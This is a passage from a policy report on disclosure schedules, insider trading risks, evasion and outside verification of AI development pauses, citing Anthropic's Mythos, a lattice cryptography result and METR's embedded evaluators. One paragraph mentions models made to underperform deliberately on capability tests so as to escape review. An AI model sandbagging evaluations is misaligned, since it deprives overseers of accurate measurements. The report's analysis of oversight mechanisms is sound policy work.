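| Exploit a bug in a web browser | The browser's maker | Days to months |
| Break an encryption standard | Standards bodies, then everyone who uses it | Years |
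| Help somebody make a biological weapon | Nobody completely, though governments can prepare vaccines and screen DNA orders | Years, for a partial defence |
| Talk people into sending money to criminals | Nobody | No clear end |

US federal agencies are already replacing encryption that a future quantum computer could break. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives their deadlines: the end of 2030 for new key-exchange methods on the most important systems, the end of 2031 for digital signatures on those systems, and 2035 for the rest. If a model broke one of the replacement standards, a 90-day blackout would give administrators time to disconnect their most sensitive systems, but it would cover only a tiny part of the time needed to replace the standard again.

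The developer can usually make its own model safer, for example by adding filters that block dangerous requests, but this doesn't help once a rival's model has the same ability.

### GPT-2 and the Mythos vulnerabilities

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages:

| Date (2019) | Parameters |
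|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI did not fix the dates of GPT-2's staged release in advance. It announced what the full model could do nine months before releasing it, which gave the public notice but also gave others time to copy the model. By August 2019, two young researchers had published their own version of the full-size model, using about $50,000 of free cloud computing. In November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may be because the delay helped, or because the model was never very dangerous.

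Anthropic also described Mythos publicly while limiting access to it, in this case to selected defenders. But Mythos had found thousands of flaws in other people's software, and developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential bugs when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's latest AI model identifies thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities*.

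Anthropic follows a schedule much like Project Zero's. It publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes first, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. The company points out that published flaws therefore lag behind what its models can find, so a rule meant to protect software users also delays the public's knowledge of how capable the models are.

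By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12 percent. Some reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling the company. Still, the reports averaged more than seven per project, and volunteers run many such projects. A deadline can hurry a vendor with engineers to spare much more than it can hurry one overworked maintainer. If many deadlines expire before anyone has time to write a fix, publication will mainly help attackers. An AI developer that finds this many flaws could offer patches with its reports or spread out the deadlines.

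Secrecy among the early users caused a separate problem, since the people who first receive a warning may not know who else needs it. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that partners in the Mythos programme had asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that partners could share important findings. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had pressed for this change because the programme left out most financial supervisors.

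### The lattice result

Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe even a quantum computer could not solve these problems at the sizes in use. Two US standards use lattice cryptography, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the subject. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than any in use. Reviewers told NPR that an attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic said the result slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the family of lattices behind both standards.

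Anthropic privately shared the findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also gave drafts to the US government. The public got access 14 days after the cryptographers. Anthropic disclosed the method by putting the papers and machine-checked proofs online, as Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) reports. It did not release the models that had found the method.

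Some of the delay before publication is usually needed to check the result. In July, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of another encryption standard, AES. Claude developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

The news began to leak during the two weeks. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson repeated rumours that an AI company could quickly factor large numbers, which would break RSA, an encryption method used across the internet. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that he later stressed these were only rumours. On 27 November he wrote that a theoretical advance was coming and would not endanger systems in use.

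Two days later, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new, independent panel of 21 researchers who advise on how to disclose cryptographic breaks. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). On the site, the group promised a statement but didn't say what it would be about. In reply to a claim that an AI company had cracked RSA, Elon Musk said he had "heard this from a few people". Anthropic and three US government offices did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to its article *Anthropic plans announcement around ‘the security of post-quantum encryption’, sources say* (2026).

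Ciaran Martin, Britain's former head of cyber security, called the handling a circus, according to Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken*. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners. In *How to Respond*, Knodel (2026) puts more of the blame on the commentators and wishes everyone had waited patiently. But patience was unlikely, because so many people knew part of the story and cryptocurrency owners had money at stake.

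A short public notice on 16 November could have prevented much of the alarm. Anthropic could have named the subject, said that reviewers saw no threat to systems in use, and promised to release the papers on 30 November. For a harmless result, such a notice would have had almost no downside.

If a developer regularly reassures the public about every harmless result, though, attackers can infer from a notice without reassurance that there is something worth finding. Project Zero reduces this problem by listing many cases in the same format, so one entry reveals little. AI developers have fewer findings of this importance, but they could add to the list by publishing failed attacks, as Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, urged them to do on 20 November. A rumour about RSA would be easier to dismiss if AI companies regularly reported how their latest models had done against it.

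### How long the law allows a developer to stay silent

Several laws and codes limit how long a company may keep an incident to itself.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or for the 24-hour notice a suitable authority such as the police |
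| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US securities rules | Material cyber incidents at listed companies | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | The public |

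Only the securities rule requires prompt publication. California's public records law exempts the reports the state receives under SB 53, so a developer can meet its reporting duty without the public learning what it reported.

The securities rule also has a formal procedure for delay. Suppose a company decides on Monday 7 December 2026 that a break-in is material. It must disclose it by Friday 11 December, unless the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can then allow up to 30 more days, to 10 January, and another 30, to 9 February. In extraordinary circumstances that affect national security, the Attorney General can allow a final 60 days, to 10 April. AT&T received two such delays in 2024 before it disclosed that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers.

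The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) argues that this rule has made companies disclose cyber incidents faster and in a more comparable form. It found no similar practice for AI. Of 7,856 AI-related announcements filed by US-listed companies between November 2022 and September 2025, almost all concerned commercial matters and few mentioned safety, though the researchers had not yet analysed the full texts.

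These rules mostly apply after an incident, and a developer that finds in testing that its model can break into power stations has not had one. SB 53 comes closest to covering this case. It treats some deception of the developer by a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Defenders need to know about such a capability sooner than that.

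Securities law wouldn't often force a developer to hide a danger either. Quiet periods around a share offering restrict promotion but allow ordinary factual news.

### A workable schedule

A better rule would start when a developer finds a dangerous capability, and would combine Project Zero's fixed date with the securities rule's outside control over delay. The time limits below are only suggestions:

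1. Within 72 hours of confirming that a model has a capability above an agreed level of danger, the developer confidentially notifies a regulator and anyone who can repair the weakness.
2. The notice fixes a publication date 90 days after confirmation.
3. On that date the developer publishes what the model can do, who is at risk and how they can protect themselves. It may leave out the method if publishing it would mostly help attackers.
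4. A named body can postpone publication by up to 30 days at a time, with written reasons, but never beyond 180 days from confirmation. The developer may ask for an extension but can't grant itself one.
5. If attackers start using the capability or the news leaks, the developer publishes a warning within two days.

If a developer confirmed a capability on 1 March 2027, it would notify the regulator by 4 March and publish on 30 May, or by 28 August at the latest.

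*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that a government body needs if it is to receive reports of dangerous capabilities: secure handling of information, technical competence, the power to act and independence. The National Security Agency has the first two, but it also exploits flaws in other countries' systems, so it would have a reason to keep a useful flaw secret. A civilian cyber defence agency might be a better choice for computer flaws, and a health agency for biological risks. If the chosen body does nothing, publication should go ahead, so that an understaffed agency can't prolong the blackout by default.

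Rival developers may also need a warning, because their next models could have the same capability. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about risks and safeguards only with developers that contribute their own, and sharing training details only with the government. Passing the warnings through a government office would reduce antitrust risk because, as Belfield notes, competition concerns arise mainly when companies share sensitive information privately with selected rivals.

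A developer could still get around the schedule by delaying confirmation. The securities rule has the same weakness, since its four days begin only when the company decides that an incident is material, although it must decide without unreasonable delay. Counting from the first positive test would be stricter, because test runs leave dated records. Some of those first results would be wrong, but while the notice is confidential, a false alarm wastes little more than the regulator's time.

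## How insiders could profit from a schedule or get around it

When a developer keeps a dangerous capability confidential for 90 days, some people know something valuable before the public does. An unannounced pause, an extension and an early restart have the same effect. OpenAI resumed training in October 2026 but did not announce the restart for 22 days, during which its staff knew something that investors in its suppliers and rivals did not. Nothing suggests that any staff traded on it, but a system of scheduled pauses would create many such periods.

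### When news of a pause is worth money

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. A plan to halt a flagship model can therefore be material before the halt begins.

Release dates matter a great deal to a developer that sells mainly AI models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its listing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company told investors in a draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

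The direct cost of a short pause can still be small. If a new model would raise sales by 10 percent, a six-week delay costs about 1.2 percent of a year's sales. Investors would care more if the delay let a rival take the lead, or if the company had paused because it found a serious fault. So even a short pause may be material because of the reason for it.

Many people outside the company's management can learn of a pause early:

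| Who | What they may learn | What restrains them now |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The decision and the reason for it | Insider trading law and company policy |
| Outside evaluators | Test results that could start or end a pause | Confidentiality agreements and their own employer's rules |
| Government officials | How a review is going and whether it will run late | Insider trading law, which Congress expressly applied to federal officials in 2012 |
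| Cloud suppliers | That a large training run has not started | Confidentiality terms in their contracts |
| Early-access customers | How good the model is and when wider access is due | The terms of their access |

Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Its suppliers include SpaceXAI, which is also a competitor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available. A company supplying that much computing power might notice that a training run was late, although it might not know why.

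### Anthropic's listing and the delayed training run

Anthropic is the first developer whose own shares investors could trade on news of a pause. It submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC confidentially on 1 June 2026 and filed publicly on 26 October. Nearly a third of the 335-page public filing covered risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Tech Trenches found the delay to the next pretraining run mentioned in those pages, along with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

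The October filing disclosed the delay more than three weeks before the shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei's essay of 30 November added a more precise length, the possibility of an extension and the 14-day waiting period. Anyone who knew these details between the listing and the essay had some private information, but the most important fact, the delay itself, was already public.

On the day of the essay, the shares rose from the previous trading day's close of $91.88. They were up about 8 percent at $98.85 in early trading, according to The Straits Times. They last traded at $106.45, up 15.9 percent, according to *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated MarketBeat news alert.

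Other events that day could explain the rise, so it should not be credited to the essay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported. Funds that track an index have to buy its shares. Before the listing, one analytics firm estimated that such funds would want about 28 percent of the shares on offer, and Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026) explains that other traders buy ahead of them. Slightly more than half of the day's rise came after the early price that The Straits Times reported. MarketBeat lists an analyst's estimate of Anthropic's revenue as good news that day and the delay as bad news.

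The move was also far too large for a six-week delay to explain in either direction. The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so a rise of $14.57 per share added roughly $260 billion, about 15 times the company's third-quarter revenue. The shares were very volatile. According to finanzen.net's *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), they fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $123.20 on 3 December.

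An insider who had read the essay in advance would not have known which way to trade. If she had bet that the delay would hurt the shares, she would have lost money. The trade would still have been illegal, because the law forbids insiders from trading on important information even when they guess wrong. But the episode suggests that insiders may find it harder to profit from news of a voluntary pause than from news of a failed drug trial.

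### Trading plans for the whole staff

According to a report by The Information that The Standard carried, Anthropic was considering in July whether to require all employees to use 10b5-1 plans, which fix trades in advance, for any sales of their shares. Companies usually reserve these plans for senior executives and some finance and legal staff.

Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes the rules at the time of the listing. Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, most need a plan that sets the terms of their sales in advance, and they can adopt one only during a five-day window around each quarterly report. Many must wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum for ordinary staff. An engineer who adopts a plan on 8 February 2027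 could first sell on 9 April, on the terms she had already set, whatever she learned in the meantime about a pause.

The policy also has a safety advantage. An adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider that it could make executives more willing to discuss sensitive matters with staff. A company could instead tell fewer people about a pause, but then fewer people could object that it was ending the pause too soon.

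A sixty-day wait may be too short. Larcker and colleagues found that suspicious returns disappeared when executives waited longer than that, but most of what those executives knew would have come out in the next quarterly report. A secret about a model can last longer. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and an employee who knew in February how long the hold would last could have adopted a trading plan then and sold in April with the same advantage. Anthropic could prevent this by barring anyone who knows of an unannounced pause from adopting a plan until the pause is public.

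A trading plan also does not control when the news comes out. An executive with a sale due on 9 April has a reason to announce a successful restart before that date and a postponement after it. The remedy is a deadline for announcing any change to a pause, so that nobody who owns shares can choose the date.

### Shares in other companies

A trading plan at Anthropic covers Anthropic's shares. News of a pause could also affect the share prices of chipmakers, rival developers, cybersecurity firms, and Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products.

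US law can reach insiders who use news about their own company to trade in a similar one, which lawyers call "shadow trading". In the Panuwat case, a jury found a drug company executive liable for such a trade in April 2024, and the court ordered him to pay about $321,000, three times his profit. He appealed. The theory could also cover an AI company employee who learns that her company will withhold its best model for four months and buys shares in its closest listed rival.

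The theory applies only if the information is material to the company whose shares the employee buys and she owes somebody a duty not to use it. A pause at Anthropic might hardly affect Amazon's cloud revenue, for instance. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has to pay for its Amazon, Google and Microsoft contracts "regardless of actual usage". A pause would much more clearly be material to a small listed company whose main customer is the AI developer that is pausing.

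The wording of the employer's policy also matters, as it did in Panuwat's case. An AI developer could forbid staff from trading the securities of any company that a release decision might affect, and keep a list of those companies. Evaluators and government reviewers need a similar list because they see several developers' secrets.

### Bets on release dates

Prediction markets offer a simpler way to profit. They sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer releases its next model by 31 March, and it trades at 70 cents. An employee who knows of an unannounced pause until May can buy the opposite side for about 30 cents and more than triple her money. She doesn't have to guess how investors will react, and she can trade on news about unlisted developers such as OpenAI.

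The amounts can be large. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer who allegedly looked up unpublished results of the company's annual list of popular searches and bet on them on the prediction market Polymarket. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that he allegedly risked about $2.7 million and made about $1.2 million. Google said the tool he used was available to all employees, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026). Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that he asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

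A month before the Google case, prosecutors charged a US soldier with betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He allegedly gained almost $410,000 on about $33,000 of wagers, according to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*, and has pleaded not guilty. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a case closer to that of an AI evaluator, who, like an auditor, learns the secrets of the companies being checked.

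None of these prosecutions concerned the release of an AI model. In the nearest known case at an AI developer, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, *Wired* reported in February 2026. OpenAI did not disclose what the employee had bet on, so it is unclear whether the bets concerned a release.

Mondaq explains that both the Google case and the soldier's case rest on the idea that people may not use information they received in a position of trust for private bets. That theory would fit bets on a release date well, and *New Bets, New Risks* lists product-release dates among the facts that employees might exploit. But National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs* says the Google case leaves open whether breaking a confidentiality policy is enough for liability. The engineer was also allegedly living in Switzerland and using a market outside the United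 States, so the case will test how far US regulators' authority extends.

Prosecutors may find it harder to use the wire fraud law, one of their usual tools, against officials. According to Mondaq, secret government information may not count as "property" under that law because it has no commercial value. A date in a government review could raise the same problem, although commodities law has its own rule for government information.

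Bets can also distort the release decision itself. An evaluator who has bet on whether a model will be released by June has a reason to ask for more time or to avoid asking, depending on the bet. Employers can forbid anyone who works on AI releases from betting on them, whether or not the bet uses secret information, much as a trading blackout bars insiders from trading shares.

### A date that nobody can move

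A published schedule leaves insiders with less private information to trade on. Suppose a developer's shares will be worth $100 if its next model comes out on 1 April and $94 if it slips to July. The market price depends on how confident outsiders are in the April date, and an insider who knows the real date gains the difference between that price and the true value on each share traded.

| Outsiders' confidence in April | Share price | Gain from knowing it is on time | Gain from knowing it will slip | Average gain |
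|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $97.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 70 percent | $98.20 | $1.80 | $4.20 | $2.52 |
| 90 percent | $99.40 | $0.60 | $5.40 | $1.08 |
| 100 percent | $100.00 | None | Cannot happen | None |

With no schedule, outsiders may be evenly split, and inside knowledge is worth an average of $3.00 per share. A schedule that the developer keeps nine times in ten cuts this average by almost two-thirds. If the developer can move the date at will and does so three times in ten, most of the value comes back. The average assumes that outsiders judge the odds correctly.

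The table also implies that as a schedule becomes more credible, surprises become rarer but each one becomes more profitable. An insider who learns that a trusted date will slip gains $5.40, compared with $3.00 when there was no schedule. Trading rules are therefore still necessary after a developer has built a good record, and they matter most in the days around a change to the schedule.

Anthropic can extend its own delay beyond January, and its staff will probably learn of its decision before investors do. The 14-day waiting period is even less visible, because outsiders don't know when a model has finished training.

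A developer must be free to stop at once if it finds a danger, so it can't promise never to change a date. It could promise to announce every unscheduled pause within, say, two business days, and to announce an early restart before it happens. People who knew about the change would not trade or bet until it was announced. If an announcement would help attackers, as with an unrepaired software flaw, the trading ban would have to last as long as the secrecy.

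### Using a model while withholding it

Companies have their own reasons to get around a schedule. The simplest way is to keep using an unreleased model internally, which means they lose less by waiting than the public might think.

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its staff "heavily" used an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and data generation. It had no plans to release the model externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The case shows how useful a withheld model can be to its owner, but Anthropic did not evade any restriction, because no rule limited internal use and the company reported it openly.

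A rule that stops only sales would not restrict these internal uses. To cover them, the rule has to count internal deployment as a form of release and name the forbidden uses. Anthropic's own waiting period bars "research", but it is unclear whether that includes having a model produce or grade training data for its successor. Listing those tasks would remove the doubt and make it harder to claim the safety exemption for other work.

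### New names and small steps

When a rule applies only to models above a threshold, a developer gains by staying just below it. The developer might describe a new model as a minor update or split one large improvement across several releases.

Suppose a review is required when a model scores at least five points higher than its predecessor on a capability index. A developer could avoid review by splitting an eight-point gain into four updates of two points each. If the rule instead measured the gain since the last reviewed model, the third update would trigger a review because the total gain would have reached six points.

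US banking law deals with a similar trick. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and customers may not split a deposit to avoid the report. Prosecutors must prove that intent, though, and a developer could nearly always give a technical reason for releasing in stages. A cumulative threshold would apply regardless of intent.

There is no good public evidence that a developer has renamed a model to escape a pause. But version numbers are a poor guide to risk even when nobody is trying to mislead. When Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos at the start of September, it said its safeguards would intervene 85 percent less often on questions about medicine or biology, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic was responding to complaints that the models refused legitimate requests, and it may have struck a better balance. Still,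 loosening safeguards that much can change what users can do as much as a new model can. A threshold should therefore apply to the product as sold, with its safeguards, and not only to the underlying model.

Developers could also try to keep the measured score low. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might deliberately make its models underperform on tests of AI research ability. It thinks auditors could probably detect this if they had enough access. A developer would have less reason to try if the penalty for a false score were much larger than the cost of a review.

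### Work done before the pause or by somebody else

A pause announced in advance gives a developer time to prepare. Before a temporary halt to training, a company could have its current models produce training data, then store it and use it after the halt ends. The AI Futures Project identifies this early data generation as one of the main weaknesses of such a halt.

A hypothetical developer will finish training one model on day 60. It would normally spend the next 60 days generating data for the successor and another 60 training it, and finish on day 180. A 90-day pause on both activities, starting on day 60, would delay the successor to day 270. But if the developer generates the data before day 60, perhaps by taking computing power away from customers, it can start training on day 150 and finish on day 210. The 90-day pause then delays the successor by only 30 days.

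No developer is known to have stockpiled model-generated data to blunt a pause, and few pauses have come with enough notice to make it worthwhile. The incentive resembles the magnet effect in share trading, where investors hurry to sell before a halt. Long notice reduces what insiders can gain from private information, but it gives companies more time to stockpile. A rule could ease this conflict by restricting data that a frontier model generated after the announcement. The developer could not use the data until the pause had ended and a further period, equal to the time it had saved, had passed. Auditors would need dated records of where the data came from.

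A developer could also have another company do the work. For example, the AI Futures Project says an outside firm could use the developer's model to generate data or run training exercises, grade the results and send them back. The developer could get a similar benefit from records of its customers' ordinary use. The group suggests that restricted companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

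Those bans would interfere with ordinary business. AI-generated text is now mixed into many commercial data sets, so a strict ban on buying any of it could stop legitimate purchases, and developers use customer records to fix faults. A narrower rule might cover only data produced with a restricted model, and hold the developer responsible for what its contractors, resellers and part-owners do with that model.

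Partners can weaken a restriction even when the developer doesn't want them to. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, through a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems. This was a security failure rather than an attempt to get round the release limit, but it briefly gave outsiders access to a model restricted to about 40 companies.

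### Previews that anyone can buy

A developer that has promised to delay general release might sell the model as a "preview". It would collect revenue and customer feedback while claiming that the real release was still to come.

Google provided an example in 2025, though it involved a safety report and not a pause. In March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to subscribers and then to free users. In April one of its product heads told TechCrunch that Google had not yet published the model's safety documentation because it considered the release "experimental". Google published a first version later that month. Its position may have been consistent with its own policy, but the "experimental" label did not make the model harder to misuse.

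The "preview" label is sometimes accurate, as it was for OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. A rule can distinguish such cases by who can get the model, whatever the release is called. If anybody can sign up and pay, the release is general. A limited preview would need a maximum number of users and an end date, or a company could expand it until it was effectively a general release.

### Are pauses timed for publicity?

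The sharpest accusation against Anthropic is that it announces danger and restraint when doing so helps it sell something. Tech Trenches lists the dates. On 4 June 2026, three days after the confidential filing, Anthropic published a report on AI that builds itself. Amodei's first essay on pacing came out 10 days before Claude Opus 5.5, and his second 11 days after the listing. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership. It admits that it cannot prove anyone timed the announcements.

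Developers have a plausible commercial motive for restraint, because it can be good marketing to customers who are nervous about security. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, a cybersecurity specialist told Fortune (2026) that working closely with industry partners "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Another researcher suggested that Anthropic might have had more than safety in mind.

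The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic launches products or takes steps towards its listing so often. It did so at least five times from 1 September to 19 November, on average just under 20 days apart. If such events came exactly 20 days apart, every day of the year would fall within ten days of one. The gaps of ten and 11 days around Amodei's two essays are therefore almost no evidence. A gap of three days or less, like the one in June, would occur by chance about a third of the time.

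The two descriptions of the delay also have an innocent explanation. A company selling shares has to disclose facts that could hurt investors, such as a slower training schedule. Lawyers also tend to advise executives to say little during an offering, which could explain why the fuller account came after the listing. That explanation is incomplete, since Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to list.

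Other evidence suggests that the pauses set Anthropic back. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That would be a lot to give up for publicity, though outsiders can't check his estimate. In his second essay he claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Zvi partly agrees, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic was also under commercial pressure to loosen restrictions before the listing, as the September update to Fable and Mythos showed.

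A pause can be both sincere and well publicised, and its motive does not change how much it reduces risk. Motive matters more for predicting whether the company will pause again when doing so would attract no public attention. A disclosure deadline would also help here. If Anthropic had been required to publish the length and conditions of its delay within a few days of deciding on it, it could not have chosen which week to describe them.

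## How outsiders could verify a pause

A deadline for announcing a pause helps outsiders only if they can tell whether the announcement is true. Anyone can see that a company has not released a model, but outsiders cannot directly see whether it has used a finished model for research, because that happens on the company's own computers.

### Three claims, from easy to hard

| Claim | What would show a breach | What outsiders could miss |
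|---|---|---|
| No general release | Anybody can sign up and use the model | Internal use, sales to selected customers, a new model sold under an old name |
| No pretraining | Thousands of chips work on one job for weeks, and staff, suppliers or auditors notice | Smaller runs, a run under a misleading label, preparation for the run |
| No use in capability research | Internal records connect the model to work on its successor | Work mislabelled as safety research, unrecorded use, ideas that staff carry to another project |

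Release dates are easy to observe. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that outside groups could keep a tally of releases, although somebody would still have to decide which ones count. Outsiders can also run the same tests on a product every day to see whether it has changed. Tech Trenches cites a tracker run by Marginlab, which found in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 had scored well below its usual level on a coding test for five days in a row. A sudden rise in scores might mean that a developer had released a stronger model under an old name, though a change of settings can also affect scores.

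Public models are a poor guide to what a company has internally. Zvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models undermine that argument.

Pretraining is easier to detect than research use because it occupies a great many chips for weeks, and many employees and suppliers have to know about it. Research use may leave no trace outside the company. Two employees can send the new model almost identical requests, one for an exempt security project and the other to improve the next model.

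### Proving that a plan existed

A developer can use a cryptographic hash function to prove when it made a plan without revealing the plan at the time. The function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

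Suppose that on 1 September 2027 a developer writes a file that says "Pretraining of our next model will start on 8 November 2027", followed by a long random number, and publishes only the file's fingerprint. On 1 November it announces that it will delay the run until 10 January, and it publishes the file. Anybody can then compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one from September. If they match, the developer had written down the November date by 1 September and did not invent it later to make an ordinary schedule look like a nine-week delay.

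The random number keeps the plan secret in the meantime. Without it, a rival who guessed the wording could compute the fingerprint for every date in the year and see which one matched.

A fingerprint does not prove that the developer intended to follow the plan or that it did follow it. A dishonest developer could also publish 12 fingerprints for 12 different start dates and later reveal only the most flattering one. A simple remedy is to allow only one numbered fingerprint per model and require the developer to eventually reveal the plan behind each one.

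### METR inside Anthropic

Someone with access to the company has to check what it did. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to slow down, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that they could check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

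METR studied the research speed-up inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its other work there is the embedded programme, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. According to Chan and Huamani, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the study began well before the programme and is separate from it.

For the study, Anthropic gave METR figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* includes this list in a German version of METR's own summary. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

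Despite the heavy redactions, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, Infobae reports. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster.

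That defence is reasonable for a study of research methods but would be much weaker for an audit of a pause, where the main findings are dates and whether the company kept to them. An earlier project suggests that redactions need not always be so extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything further that was important to its conclusions.

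The embedded programme gives METR stronger rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

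Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
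| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | As in the second tier |

These terms followed difficult negotiations. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

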